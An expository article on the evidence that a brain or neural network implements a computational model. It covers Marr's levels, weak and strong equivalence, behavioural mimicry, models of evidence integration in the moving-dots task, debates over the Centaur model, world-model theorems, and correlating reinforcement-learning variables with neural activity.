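# Evidence that a brain or an artificial network implements a computational model

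## What it means for a system to implement a computational model

A computational model is a procedure exact enough to run. It takes inputs, computes intermediate quantities called inner variables, and produces outputs. An inner variable might be a running total or a prediction error, which is the gap between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Psychologists and neuroscientists write such models to explain how people and animals perceive, learn and choose. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside artificial neural networks, write them to explain what a network has learned in training.

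A brain or a network implements a model if it has parts whose states and causal relations correspond to the model's internal variables and steps. This is a claim about the system's internal workings, though the first evidence for it usually comes from the system's behavior.

The same question arises for brains and artificial networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people design the procedure by which a network learns but do not specify what it learns. Researchers therefore have to discover how a network works, much as they do with a brain. But they can record and alter every unit of a network, within the limits of computing power, and cannot do anything close to that with a brain. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) treat networks as a test bed for this reason in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Even full access does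 not settle whether a network implements a given model, because a complete record of its activity does not by itself identify the algorithm it runs.

### Function and algorithm

The usual starting point is a scheme of three levels that the vision scientist David Marr explained with a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982). The top level concerns what the register computes and why. It adds, because addition is defined by the conditions we ordinarily expect a fair bill to meet: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately doesn't change it either, and returning an item cancels its price.

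The middle level is how the register adds. It consists of a way of writing numbers and an algorithm, which is a sequence of steps that turns the inputs into the output. Cash registers usually use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. The bottom level is the physical device, the gears or transistors that perform the steps.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, because many algorithms can compute the same function and one algorithm can run on very different hardware. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the register. W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built a machine out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays tic-tac-toe by a standard procedure that never loses.

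Marr thought the top level mattered most. Nobody can understand bird flight by studying only feathers, on Marr's comparison; one needs aerodynamics first, and then the shapes of feathers and wings make sense. Claims that a brain implements a model sit lower down. They pick out one algorithm from the many that compute the function and assert that this particular hardware runs it. (Marr's own label for the bottom level is "hardware implementation". Philosophers of computation use the word for the relation between an algorithm and a device.)

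### Two machines for one task

A simple task shows how different the algorithms that compute the same function can be. A person sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. The answer is yes for two diamonds beside two smiling faces. It is also yes for a diamond and a square beside a smiling face and a frowning face, since neither pair matches. The answer is no for two diamonds beside a smiling face and a frowning face.

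The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of the task in 1983, and researchers have used it to test abstract thought because it requires judging a relation between relations. Geiger and colleagues report that humans and chimpanzees pass, while other primates and pigeons have not. Two-year-olds and chimpanzees pass only if the experimenter gives them explicit symbols to work with. Trained neural networks can also pass, even with objects that were not in their training.

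Suppose that each object is one of two kinds, written 0 or 1. An input is then four digits, A1 and A2 for the first pair, A3 and A4 for the second. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that works in two steps:

- B1 is 1 if A1 = A2 and 0 otherwise; B2 is 1 if A3 = A4 and 0 otherwise.
- The answer C is yes if B1 = B2 and no otherwise.

B1 and B2 are the circuit's inner variables, "pair 1 same" and "pair 2 same". The table gives their values for every possible input.

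| Input (pair 1, pair 2) | Pair 1 same | Pair 2 same | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 00 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 00 01 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 00 10 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 00 11 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 01 00 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 01 01 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 01 10 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 01 11 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 10 00 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 10 01 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 10 10 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 10 11 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 11 00 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 11 01 | 1 | 0 | no |
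| 11 10 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 11 11 | 1 | 1 | yes |

Another machine, a lookup table, holds a list of the sixteen inputs with an answer beside each. It finds the row that matches the input and reads off the answer. The earlier table without its two middle columns describes this machine completely. The machine gives the same answers as the circuit on all sixteen possible inputs, so nobody can tell the two apart by presenting inputs and noting answers. But unlike the lookup table, the circuit has a place that holds "pair 2 same". Fixing B2 at 1 in the circuit changes eight of the sixteen answers. To get the same effect in the lookup table, an engineer would have to rewrite eight rows.

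A rival to the circuit may also have inner variables, but different ones. For example, a procedure that counts the ones among the four digits and answers yes when the count is even reproduces the last column exactly. Its inner variable is a running total, and the final total doesn't determine whether the second pair matches unless it is 0 or 4. Both 11 00 and 01 01 give a total of 2, but the second pair matches only in 11 00.

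Philosophers have long debated a giant version of the lookup table, a program that holds a conversation by looking up each reply. They use it to argue that a program could pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation, without being intelligent. McDermott (2013) objects that such a table could be an "optimized" version of some computational model of the mind. The small table could be made in a similar way, if an engineer ran the circuit on all sixteen inputs, wrote down the answers and threw the circuit away. The circuit's algorithm would have produced the table's answers, but the table would not run that algorithm.

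An inner variable of a model need not correspond to a single component of the physical system. Geiger and colleagues describe a small neural network in which the variable "pair 1 same" corresponds to a relation between two units. One unit receives A1 minus A2, the other receives A2 minus A1, and each outputs zero in place of a negative number. If the objects match, both units output 0. If they differ, one outputs 1 and the other 0, so the variable is 1 exactly when the two outputs are equal. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simpler model correctly describes a detailed system under intervention, defines such correspondences precisely. It needs some limit on which correspondences are allowed, because otherwise the claim that a system implements a model becomes trivial.

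### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists call these two degrees of likeness weak and strong equivalence, terms they owe largely to Zenon Pylyshyn. *Mind Body World* (Dawson, 2013) explains that two systems are weakly equivalent when they compute the same function. They are strongly equivalent when they also use the same algorithm and run it on the same architecture, meaning the same set of basic operations. The circuit, the lookup table and the counting procedure are all weakly equivalent, but no two of them are strongly equivalent.

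Dawson illustrates the limits of weak equivalence with two early programs that held typed conversations. PARRY, a model of a patient with paranoid schizophrenia, stored values for fear, anger and mistrust, which shaped its replies. Forty psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with human patients, and did no better than chance at telling them apart. ELIZA, whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, worked more simply. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and put fragments of the sentence into templates, yet some users were very hard to convince that it was not human. The psychiatrists' failure is evidence that PARRY's replies resembled those of patients, but it does not show whether anything in a patient corresponds to PARRY's three variables.

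Evidence for strong equivalence must cover a system's intermediate steps as well as its output, because Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, required a strongly equivalent model to reveal every basic representational state the system passes through. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon looked for such states by asking people to think aloud as they worked on puzzles. In their best-known puzzle, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a digit. One person worked on it for twenty minutes and spoke 2,186 words. Newell and Simon turned the words into a graph of 238 states of knowledge, then wrote a program of 14 rules that accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of the graph. Matching the graph is far more demanding than matching the final sum, but the graph is based on what the person reported, and Pylyshyn warned that people miss some states and make up reasons for others afterwards.

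Pylyshyn held that every algorithm presupposes some architecture, so no description of a process is neutral. For example, "compare A1 with A2" is one operation in the circuit but takes two units and two subtractions in the small neural network. A claim of implementation is best taken as a claim about the variables the model names, at the model's level of detail, which leaves the finer steps open. This claim is much stronger than weak equivalence but weaker than strong equivalence, which also requires the same basic operations.

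### The "as if" reading and the mechanistic reading

A psychologist who fits the circuit to a child's answers may mean only that the child answers as if she were running it. On this "as if" reading, the model summarises the child's behaviour and implies nothing about her brain. On the mechanistic reading, the circuit also describes what goes on inside the child.

The best reason for the "as if" reading is that it is enough for much of what people want from a model. *When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) lists uses of models besides explanation, which include making precise predictions, summarising data and designing experiments. Ptolemy's model, for example, traces the planets' paths through the night sky without explaining them. A modeller who claims only to summarise the data also avoids asserting more than behavioural data can support.

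Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The model's variables must correspond to components, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the components. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), philosophers came to use "mechanism" for a structure in which the organisation and activities of parts explain what the whole does. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, applies this mapping requirement to computational models and separates those that explain from those that merely describe or predict accurately.

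The best reason to want the mapping is that a summary of behavior can fail without warning when conditions change. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, imagines a mysterious box that emits electrical spikes. A double spike normally comes before a single one, but the order reverses after a certain longer pattern. A program that reproduces this is easy to write but reveals almost nothing about the box. The box is transmitting English words in Morse code, where a single spike is *e*, a double spike is *i* and the longer pattern is *c*. The regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box transmits German instead, the regularity disappears, even though the wiring is the same.

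The two machines for the pairs task differ in a similar way. A child who runs the circuit should cope when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down, because only the inputs to "pair 2 same" have changed. A child who has memorised sixteen answers has no stored answer for arrows. Someone who prefers the "as if" reading can fairly reply that the arrow test is just more behaviour, and that a summary which covers it is a better summary. But the two readings differ in their predictions about the child's internal workings, for instance about what will happen to her answers if something disrupts whatever holds "pair 2 same".

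*Computation and cognition* (Pylyshyn, 1980) raised a further problem with models tested only against behaviour. Modellers can adjust a program after the fact until it fits a given set of observations. Pylyshyn called this the "degrees of freedom" problem and proposed independently validating both the algorithm and the architecture beneath it.

Not everyone accepts the mapping condition. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, criticises the claim that all explanation in neuroscience is mechanistic. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* argues that mechanisms depend on where their parts are, whereas psychological models describe components by function, regardless of location. In Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, for example, the positions of the boxes in the diagram need not match any arrangement in the brain. These are good objections to a general theory of explanation, and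 the second also rules out the naive idea that a mapping must match the layout of a model to the layout of the brain. But anyone who claims that a brain implements a model is committed to a mapping between the two, whether or not every explanation needs one.

### When an internal state represents something

An inner variable usually comes with a meaning. B2 is a digit, but it also stands for the fact that the second pair matches. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has summarised three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property in a given task, and Geiger and colleagues, Harding among them, apply them to B2:

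- **Information.** The state carries information about the property. B2 is 1 exactly when A3 and A4 match.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to do the task. The answer C depends on B2.
- **Misrepresentation.** The state can be wrong. Show the circuit two smiling faces and force B2 to 0, and the circuit will treat the faces as different and give the wrong answer.

A system can contain information without using it. In the lookup table, the position of the matching row is enough to work out whether the second pair matches, but no part of the machine works this out or acts on it. Barez and colleagues write that researchers between 2016 and 2019 compiled a rich catalogue of the information present in networks' activations, but they caution that drawing conclusions from such findings still requires care.

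The third condition is more contentious. Harding includes it on the view that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) defends an account without it, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success in a particular domain. It also objects to tying representation to a single task, arguing that this makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory.

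Geiger and colleagues find another complication. Imagine a network that follows the circuit except that, for one mismatched pair, its counterpart of B2 comes out as "same". It seems natural to call this an error, but doing so requires a reason to prefer the original model over a second model with the exception built in, which the network would implement perfectly. The original model may be simpler, or the larger system may tend to correct the odd answer.

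### The kinds of evidence

Evidence that a system implements a model can come from observing its behaviour, recording its internal activity, silencing that activity, or exchanging its values. Behavioural fit is how closely the model's outputs match the system's on the same inputs. The circuit and the lookup table have equal behavioural fit. Variable correspondence is a match between one of the model's inner variables and a measurable state inside the system, such as a group of neurons or units whose activity tracks the variable "pair 2 same".

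A researcher can silence that activity and see whether the answers get worse. This is a simple intervention, which means setting part of a system to a chosen state and observing what follows. An interchange intervention is a stricter test. The researcher records the state of a part during one input, puts the part in that state during another input, and checks whether the answer matches the model's prediction. For example, the circuit answers no to the input 00 01. If the researcher replaces its value for "pair 2 same" with the value recorded during 00 11, the circuit should answer yes.

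## What behavioural fit can and cannot establish

The circuit and the lookup table for the pairs task agree on every input, so no test of their answers can tell them apart. This problem is not limited to tasks with sixteen inputs. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore worked out how much an observer can learn about a simple kind of machine without opening it.

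Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. At each step, the machine receives a symbol and enters a new state that depends on the old state and the symbol. Its output depends only on its current state. The observer can feed in any sequence of symbols and record the outputs, much as a psychiatrist questions a patient (Moore's comparison).

Some machines can get from any of their states to any other. Moore proved that among all such machines that respond identically to every possible input sequence, the smallest is unique except for the names of its states. Complete knowledge of such a machine's behaviour therefore identifies the smallest equivalent machine, but does not determine how the observed machine is built.

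Suppose a machine reads an endless stream of zeros and ones and lights a lamp whenever the number of ones so far is even. One engineer builds it from a wheel with four positions that moves on one place for each 1, with the lamp lit at positions 0 and 2. Another uses a single switch that flips at each 1. The switch has two states, the fewest that a machine with this behaviour can have. An observer who knows the complete behaviour can conclude that the machine somehow distinguishes odd from even, because every machine with this behaviour must. But the wheel also holds a count from 0 to 3, which the observer cannot discover from the lamp.

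Moore proved that no finite experiment can, on its own, establish a machine's complete behaviour, because some other machine would give the same results but behave differently in further tests. For example, a combination lock behaves like a jammed one until somebody dials the right numbers. An observer can overcome this problem only by knowing the maximum number of states the machine could have. If two machines have at most *n* states each and differ in behaviour, some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 symbols will reveal the difference. Nobody knows a useful value of *n* for a brain.

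### Mimicry and the imagery debate

Psychologists faced the same difficulty in the 1970s when they argued about mental images. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had asked people whether two drawings showed the same solid object from different angles. Response times rose linearly with the angle between the drawings, as if people were turning a picture in their heads at a steady speed. Pylyshyn and others thought that the mind stores sentence-like descriptions rather than pictures.

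John Anderson argued in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that behaviour could not settle whether mental images are pictures or descriptions, and he described how to build a rival to any imagery theory. The rival uses a code that gives each image a different description. It replaces each process in the original theory with one that decodes the description, applies the original process to the image, and encodes the result. If *T* is the original process and *f* the code, the new process is *f* ∘ *T* ∘ *f*⁻¹. The rival stores only descriptions, yet it predicts the same responses, and also the same response times if the theorist assigns each new process the duration of the old one. When models with different inner workings produce the same behaviour, as here, it is called mimicry. Anderson concluded that behavioural data can test a representation only together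 with its processes, and that deciding between pictures and descriptions would require physiological evidence.

Pylyshyn replied in 1979 that the recipe does not produce a real rival, because it uses the imagery theory to build the mimic, which then carries out the original process at every step. He also objected that the mimic's response times are stipulated, whereas a good theory should derive them from its operations and from an architecture that other evidence supports. Pylyshyn also tried to make the imagery theory more testable. In an experiment published the same year, the apparent speed of mental rotation changed with the difficulty of the comparison people made, which counts against the idea that they rotate a rigid picture at a fixed rate.

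Anderson was right that a theorist can always construct a mimic. Pylyshyn's reply is a good reason to ignore mimics built for that purpose, but it gives no reason to ignore rivals that are plausible in their own right, and these are common.

### Three ways to judge moving dots

In a standard experiment on decision making, a person watches a cloud of dots on a screen. Some of the dots drift together to the left or the right while the rest flicker at random, and the person reports the direction of drift. Because the display is noisy, the sensible strategy is to add up the evidence over time, and researchers have usually assumed that people and animals do so. Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, compared three models of the task:

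- **Integration.** The model takes in a sequence of noisy samples of evidence and keeps a running total. It decides when the total reaches an upper or lower bound, or by the sign of the total if the display ends first.
- **Extrema detection.** The model examines the same kind of samples one at a time and forgets each one. It decides as soon as a single sample is extreme enough, and guesses if none is.
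- **Snapshot.** The model looks at one sample, taken at a random moment, and ignores everything else.

Only the integration model has a running total, so a neuroscientist who searches for neurons that carry one is wasting effort if the animal is detecting extremes.

Stine and colleagues first simulated 30,000 trials of each model with a display that always lasted one second. They plotted the share of rightward choices against the strength of the motion, and measured how much a brief pulse of extra motion at different moments swayed the choice. All three models produced both high accuracy and equal weight on every moment, a combination that researchers commonly treat as evidence of integration.

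Accuracy matches because each model has a free parameter for the signal-to-noise ratio of its evidence samples, which nobody can measure directly inside a person's head. A strategy that wastes evidence can therefore compensate with a higher ratio. The flat weighting has other causes. The snapshot model can look at any moment with equal probability, so its weighting is flat on average even though each decision uses only one moment. Extrema detection stops at the first extreme sample, which favours early moments, but this effect is small if extremes are rare, because the first one is then almost as likely to come late as early. The many trials that end in guesses obscure the small difference that remains.

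Varying the length of the display doesn't help much to distinguish integration from extrema detection. Accuracy should improve with more time under both strategies, because integration averages out more noise and extrema detection leaves fewer trials that end in a guess. When Stine and colleagues fitted the integration model to 20,000 simulated trials of extrema detection, the fit was so close that an experimenter might well have concluded that the data came from integration. The model fitted the snapshot data noticeably worse.

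Formal model comparison did distinguish the models. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, scores a model on its fit and penalises it for each adjustable parameter. Researchers usually treat a gap of more than 10 points as strong evidence. The BIC favoured extrema detection over integration by 70 points on data generated by extrema detection, and the snapshot model over integration by 183 points on data generated by the snapshot model. But a comparison can only rank the models it includes. Stine and colleagues also tested a version of extrema detection that, when it finds no extreme, uses the last sample instead of guessing. Although this version is nearly the same as the model that generated the extrema-detection data, it scored about 9 points worse on those data than integration did.

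Reaction times are longer when motion is weak. This rules out the snapshot model, in which the moment of looking doesn't depend on motion strength, but not extrema detection, in which weak motion takes longer to produce an extreme sample. Measured reaction times also include the time needed to see and move. Extrema detection predicts faster decisions than integration, but it fits the same reaction times if it allows 50 to 150 milliseconds longer than integration does for seeing and moving.

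Stine and colleagues tested how much data it takes to tell these two models apart. They simulated 600 datasets, half from each model, and fitted both models to each one. With 120 trials per dataset, 181 of 200 datasets did not strongly support either model. With 1,200 trials, 63 of 200 still did not. With 12,000 trials, all but one of the datasets clearly favoured the model that had generated them.

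### Separating the models in six people

Stine and colleagues then redesigned the task to remove the freedom that made mimicry possible. Each person answered when ready in some blocks, while in others the experimenter controlled how long the dots were shown. The dots were otherwise the same, so a model had to fit both kinds of block with one signal-to-noise ratio. In separate trials, all the dots moved together and the person answered as fast as possible, which gave a direct estimate of the time spent on seeing and moving. In simulations, only the model that had generated the data could meet all these constraints.

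Six people took part, with about 1,800 self-paced and 3,000 timed trials each. The table gives the result for each person.

| Person | BIC advantage of integration over extrema detection on reaction times | Better at predicting choices from average reaction times | Best account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,495 | Integration | Integration with little or no loss |
| 2 | 607 | Integration | Integration without loss |
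| 3 | 801 | Integration | Integration without loss |
| 4 | 464 | Extrema detection | Leaky integration, 0.80 s |
| 5 | 701 | Extrema detection | Leaky integration, 0.84 s |
| 6 | 889 | Integration | None satisfactory |

Leaky integration keeps a running total that fades. The figure in seconds is its time constant, the time the total would take to fall to about 37 per cent of its value if no more evidence arrived. Perfect integration has an infinite time constant and extrema detection has a time constant of zero, so the leaky model covers the range between them.

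Extrema detection failed at least one test in every person, and to fit the average reaction times it needed a signal four to seven times cleaner than integration did. The evidence for integration was more mixed, since three people looked like integrators, two lost some information, and no model explained the sixth. Averaging over the group would have hidden these differences. The experiment made the models identifiable (the evidence could single one out from its rivals) by fixing parameters that earlier experiments had left free. Without those constraints, the same six people's data could not clearly separate integration from extrema detection.

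Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues (2023) reached a firmer conclusion in *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*. They reanalysed experiments in which the experimenter had set the strength of each successive piece of evidence, so they knew exactly what each subject had received and when. Two monkeys had judged sequences of seven motion pulses, nine people had judged the tilt of five to ten striped patterns, and five rats had judged which side was louder. The integration model fitted better than the extrema-detection and snapshot models for all sixteen subjects.

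The more persuasive tests use trials on which the strategies predict different choices, such as those where the strongest single pulse pointed left but the sequence as a whole pointed right. The monkeys faced more than 3,600 such trials and usually chose the direction indicated by the whole sequence.

Another test splits the evidence into early and late parts. Suppose the early part strongly favours right and the late part is neutral. An observer who looks at only one part, chosen at random, will choose right about 75 per cent of the time, because on half the trials they see only the neutral part and have to guess. An observer who adds the parts will choose right nearly every time. The monkeys' choices followed the sum, though less closely in one animal than in the other. Among the nine people tested, accuracy alone was enough to rule out the snapshot model for eight and extrema detection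 for six, because they did better than those models could at their best.

Hyafil and colleagues gave their integration model a free weight for every position in the sequence, so it could represent any process that adds evidence, including leaky ones. Their results are good evidence that observers combine early and late evidence, but they don't show which integrating process observers use or what in the brain holds the total. Researchers have turned to recordings from neurons to investigate those questions.

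### Making behaviour more telling

Moore's machines produce one output per step regardless of how much internal processing they do, so an observer can't infer the amount of processing from their timing. In real systems, extra work usually takes extra time, so response times can be evidence of it. But the dots experiment shows that this inference works only if there is an independent way to determine how long the other stages take.

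Errors are often more informative than overall accuracy, because two procedures can both be right 90 per cent of the time and fail on different trials. For one of the monkeys that Hyafil and colleagues studied, the snapshot and extrema-detection models could have reached the animal's accuracy with suitable settings. They did not reach it with the settings that best fitted the animal's choices, probably because they could not reproduce its pattern of mistakes.

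A modeller can answer Pylyshyn's complaint about degrees of freedom by fixing a parameter in one condition and then testing the model in another with the same value. Stine and colleagues did this with the signal-to-noise ratio.

Comparing models by how well they fit behaviour requires a fitting procedure that works. Researchers can test the procedure by simulating data from a known model, fitting every candidate to those data, and checking whether they recover the original model and its parameters. Simulation can also reveal mistaken expectations about what a model predicts. Hyafil and colleagues expected weak evidence to have almost no effect on choices under extrema detection, and designed an analysis to test for this. But when they simulated the fitted extrema-detection model, weak evidence had the same steady effect as under integration, because the model included so much sensory noise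 that even weak samples often crossed its threshold. The analysis could not distinguish the two strategies, so they reported it as inconclusive.

In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) advise simulating the models before running the experiment, and insist that rival models should have a real chance of being right. Their running example is a choice between two slot machines with unknown payouts. One of their models learns the value of each machine from its rewards, while another ignores rewards and tends to repeat its recent choices. A person who has found the better machine will keep choosing it, and on those trials both models predict the same choice.

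### Centaur

Fitting one task well proves little, but fitting many might prove more. Centaur is the obvious test case. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) added a small number of parameters to Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta, and trained them on records of human choices. The records, called Psych-101, cover 160 psychology experiments written out in English, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Given the transcript of a session so far, Centaur predicts the person's next choice.

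The standard score is the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made, averaged over choices. Lower is better, and a coin flip between two options scores 0.69. On people left out of the training data, Centaur scored 0.44, specialised cognitive models 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. Centaur therefore typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

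Centaur also did well on experiments it had not seen. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets. Another had three options instead of the two in a closely related training task, and Centaur scored 0.42 on it against 0.98 for the specialised model (lower is better). Centaur also predicted answers to logical reasoning problems better than Llama did, although Binz and colleagues had deliberately excluded that subject from the training data.

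Centaur's margin over the specialised models comes partly from how the comparison was set up. In the preprint *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) gave each specialised model one set of parameters for all participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this puts such models at a disadvantage, because researchers normally fit them to each person separately. Centaur can still adjust to a person when their earlier choices are included in its input.

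Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition, which has yet to be worked out. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, say that the preprint made a bolder claim, which the published paper toned down. They think Centaur is a step in the wrong direction, towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Existing theories of cognition rule out some results, such as better memory for longer lists, whereas a system like Centaur could probably learn to reproduce any regularity in its training data. Binz and colleagues found that the trained Centaur predicted human players in economic games correctly 64 per cent of the time, but an artificial player only 35 per cent of the time. This shows that training tuned Centaur to people, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about what the same method could have learned from other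 data.

Several critics asked where Centaur's predictions come from. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of a person's choices, such as a habit of repeating or alternating. Centaur still beat specialised models when it was given no description of the task, but it did worse than them on some tasks when it was given no choice history.

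Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran similar tests on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when the instructions were removed, and also when the instructions told it always to answer J. It still beat them on two when only the list of choices was left. It did best with the original text, so it was making some use of the task. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions, but their first two tests only weakly support this. The remaining text still described each trial and its payoff, and a system trained to predict people should ignore an instruction that the people in the transcript are visibly not following. The result with only the list of choices is much harder to explain away. A predictor given no description of the task can beat a cognitive model of it, so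 a better score is poor evidence of a better account of how people do the task.

Namazova and colleagues had Centaur act as the participant, feeding its own choices back to it. People mostly repeat their last choice, so a model that always predicts a repeat is right on most trials, but when it runs on its own choices it never switches options. In one test, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all, while the untuned Llama predicted choices less well but adapted better. The benchmark was a simulated learner, not human data. People generally do well on a card-sorting test that was outside Centaur's training set, but Centaur made far more errors on it than they do.

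The two groups disagree about how Centaur behaves in a task where people explore more when they have more choices ahead of them. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on its own and found that its winnings and its tendency to explore resembled people's. Namazova and colleagues later measured how often it chose the better option as the trials went on, and found neither the effect of having more choices ahead nor the human pattern of improvement. Both can be right, because Centaur could match people's overall winnings and exploration even if its choices changed differently over the trials.

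Bowers and colleagues (2025) object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that the system has none of the basic limits of a human mind. Science (2025) reported critics' complaints that it could recall too many digits and respond faster than humans can. These are failures of behavioural fit, and they appear as soon as researchers look beyond the kind of data the system learned from.

Binz and colleagues found that people responded more slowly when Centaur's predictions were less certain. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) reply that this uncertainty is calculated from the predicted choice probabilities, so it adds no independent evidence about process. They also tested whether untuned language models could match Centaur if allowed to look up information about the task. On one task the best of them scored 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is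 better). But when the researchers removed the current trial's reward from the material available for lookup, two of the models worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, near chance, which makes the comparison a weak argument against Centaur.

Da Pelo and colleagues also graded Centaur for that task on a scale from 0 to 1, giving it 0.96 for matching human performance and 0.17 for sharing the structure that theories of human learning require. The low grade depends partly on a rule that learning during the task must change the system's parameters. That rule is debatable because language models can also learn from the contents of their prompt. Even so, the gap between the grades fairly reflects the evidence, which supports a match in performance much more strongly than a match in structure.

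Binz has accepted part of the criticism, telling The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". A case study in the Nature paper, in which people chose between two products using four expert ratings, gives a better defence of the model. A separate language model proposed a rule for how people chose, and Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. These choices led them to replace the strict rule with a weighted mixture of two simple strategies, which fitted as well as Centaur and which a reader can understand. Used this way, a broad predictor shows how much of people's behaviour a theory could explain and where a given theory falls short. The resulting theory still rests on behavioural evidence, and other models may make the same predictions.

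### From competence to an internal model

A more ambitious argument from behaviour is that a system may need a model of its world to cope well enough with a wide enough range of situations. Several theorems give precise versions of this claim.

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the best-known early version in 1970, under the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature, and the best regulator is the one that makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system with different actions, and these lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcome more predictable by always producing whichever of those outcomes is already more common, so it was not the best. If the actions lead to the same outcome, one of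 them is unnecessary. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one fixed response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system, but they use the word so broadly that a lookup table listing a response for each state qualifies.

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt considered an agent that makes near-optimal decisions after many different changes to its environment. They proved that anyone who knows its decisions under all these changes can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment, and that the model is exact if the agent is optimal. The proof assumes that the agent knows which change has taken place, that no single decision is best in every case, and that its decisions don't affect the variables it has to reason about.

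Their 2025 sequel, with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, removes the last restriction. It covers agents that act over many steps in an environment they can fully observe, where the rules stay fixed and every state can be reached from every other. The agent must be good at pursuing long sequences of goals. To estimate how likely an action is to have some effect, the observer asks the agent to try the action ten times and to bet beforehand on whether the effect will occur at most *k* times or more often. If the true probability is 70 per cent, a perfect agent will choose "more often" for every *k* up to 6 and "at most" from 7 upwards, so the switch at 7 out of 10 reveals the probability. Longer goals give finer estimates, but competence at one-step goals alone does not guarantee any estimate.

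These results show that behaviour can establish more than the dots experiments might suggest. An agent this competent must have information about how its world works, and an observer can recover it. But the reconstruction uses only the agent's choices, so any two agents that choose alike will yield the same model of the world, whatever is inside them. One might calculate with stored probabilities while the other looks up an action for each combination of goal and state. The theorems don't establish that any part of the agent holds the number 0.7, or that changing such a part would change what the agent does.

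A defender of behavioural evidence can reply that no physical agent has room for the table. If the pairs task had ten pairs, and the answer were yes when an even number of them differed, the table would need 1,048,576 rows, while a circuit would need ten comparisons and a way to combine them. This is a strong argument against tables, but it relies on the system's size as well as its behaviour. It doesn't help to choose between the circuit and the procedure that counts ones, because both are small.

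## Matching internal activity by correlation

Researchers can use recordings to test whether anything inside a system corresponds to a model's inner variables, a question that behaviour leaves open. The method is much the same for brains and artificial networks. Researchers compute a variable from the model, record the system's internal activity, and check whether one predicts the other.

### From choices to neurons

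Suppose a rat chooses between the left and right arms of a maze, and each arm delivers water on some trials but not others. The usual model gives each arm an action value, Q, which is an estimate of the reward to expect there. After each choice, the model updates the value of the chosen arm:

Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

R is 1 if water came and 0 if it did not. R − Q is the prediction error, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves towards the latest reward. The other arm's value does not change. The model chooses left with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_left − Q_right))), so β sets how closely choices follow the values. The table shows three trials of the model with α = 0.2, β = 2.5 and both values starting at 0.5.

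| Trial | Q left | Q right | Probability of left | Choice | Reward | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | left | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 | left | 0 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 | right | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.43 | | | |

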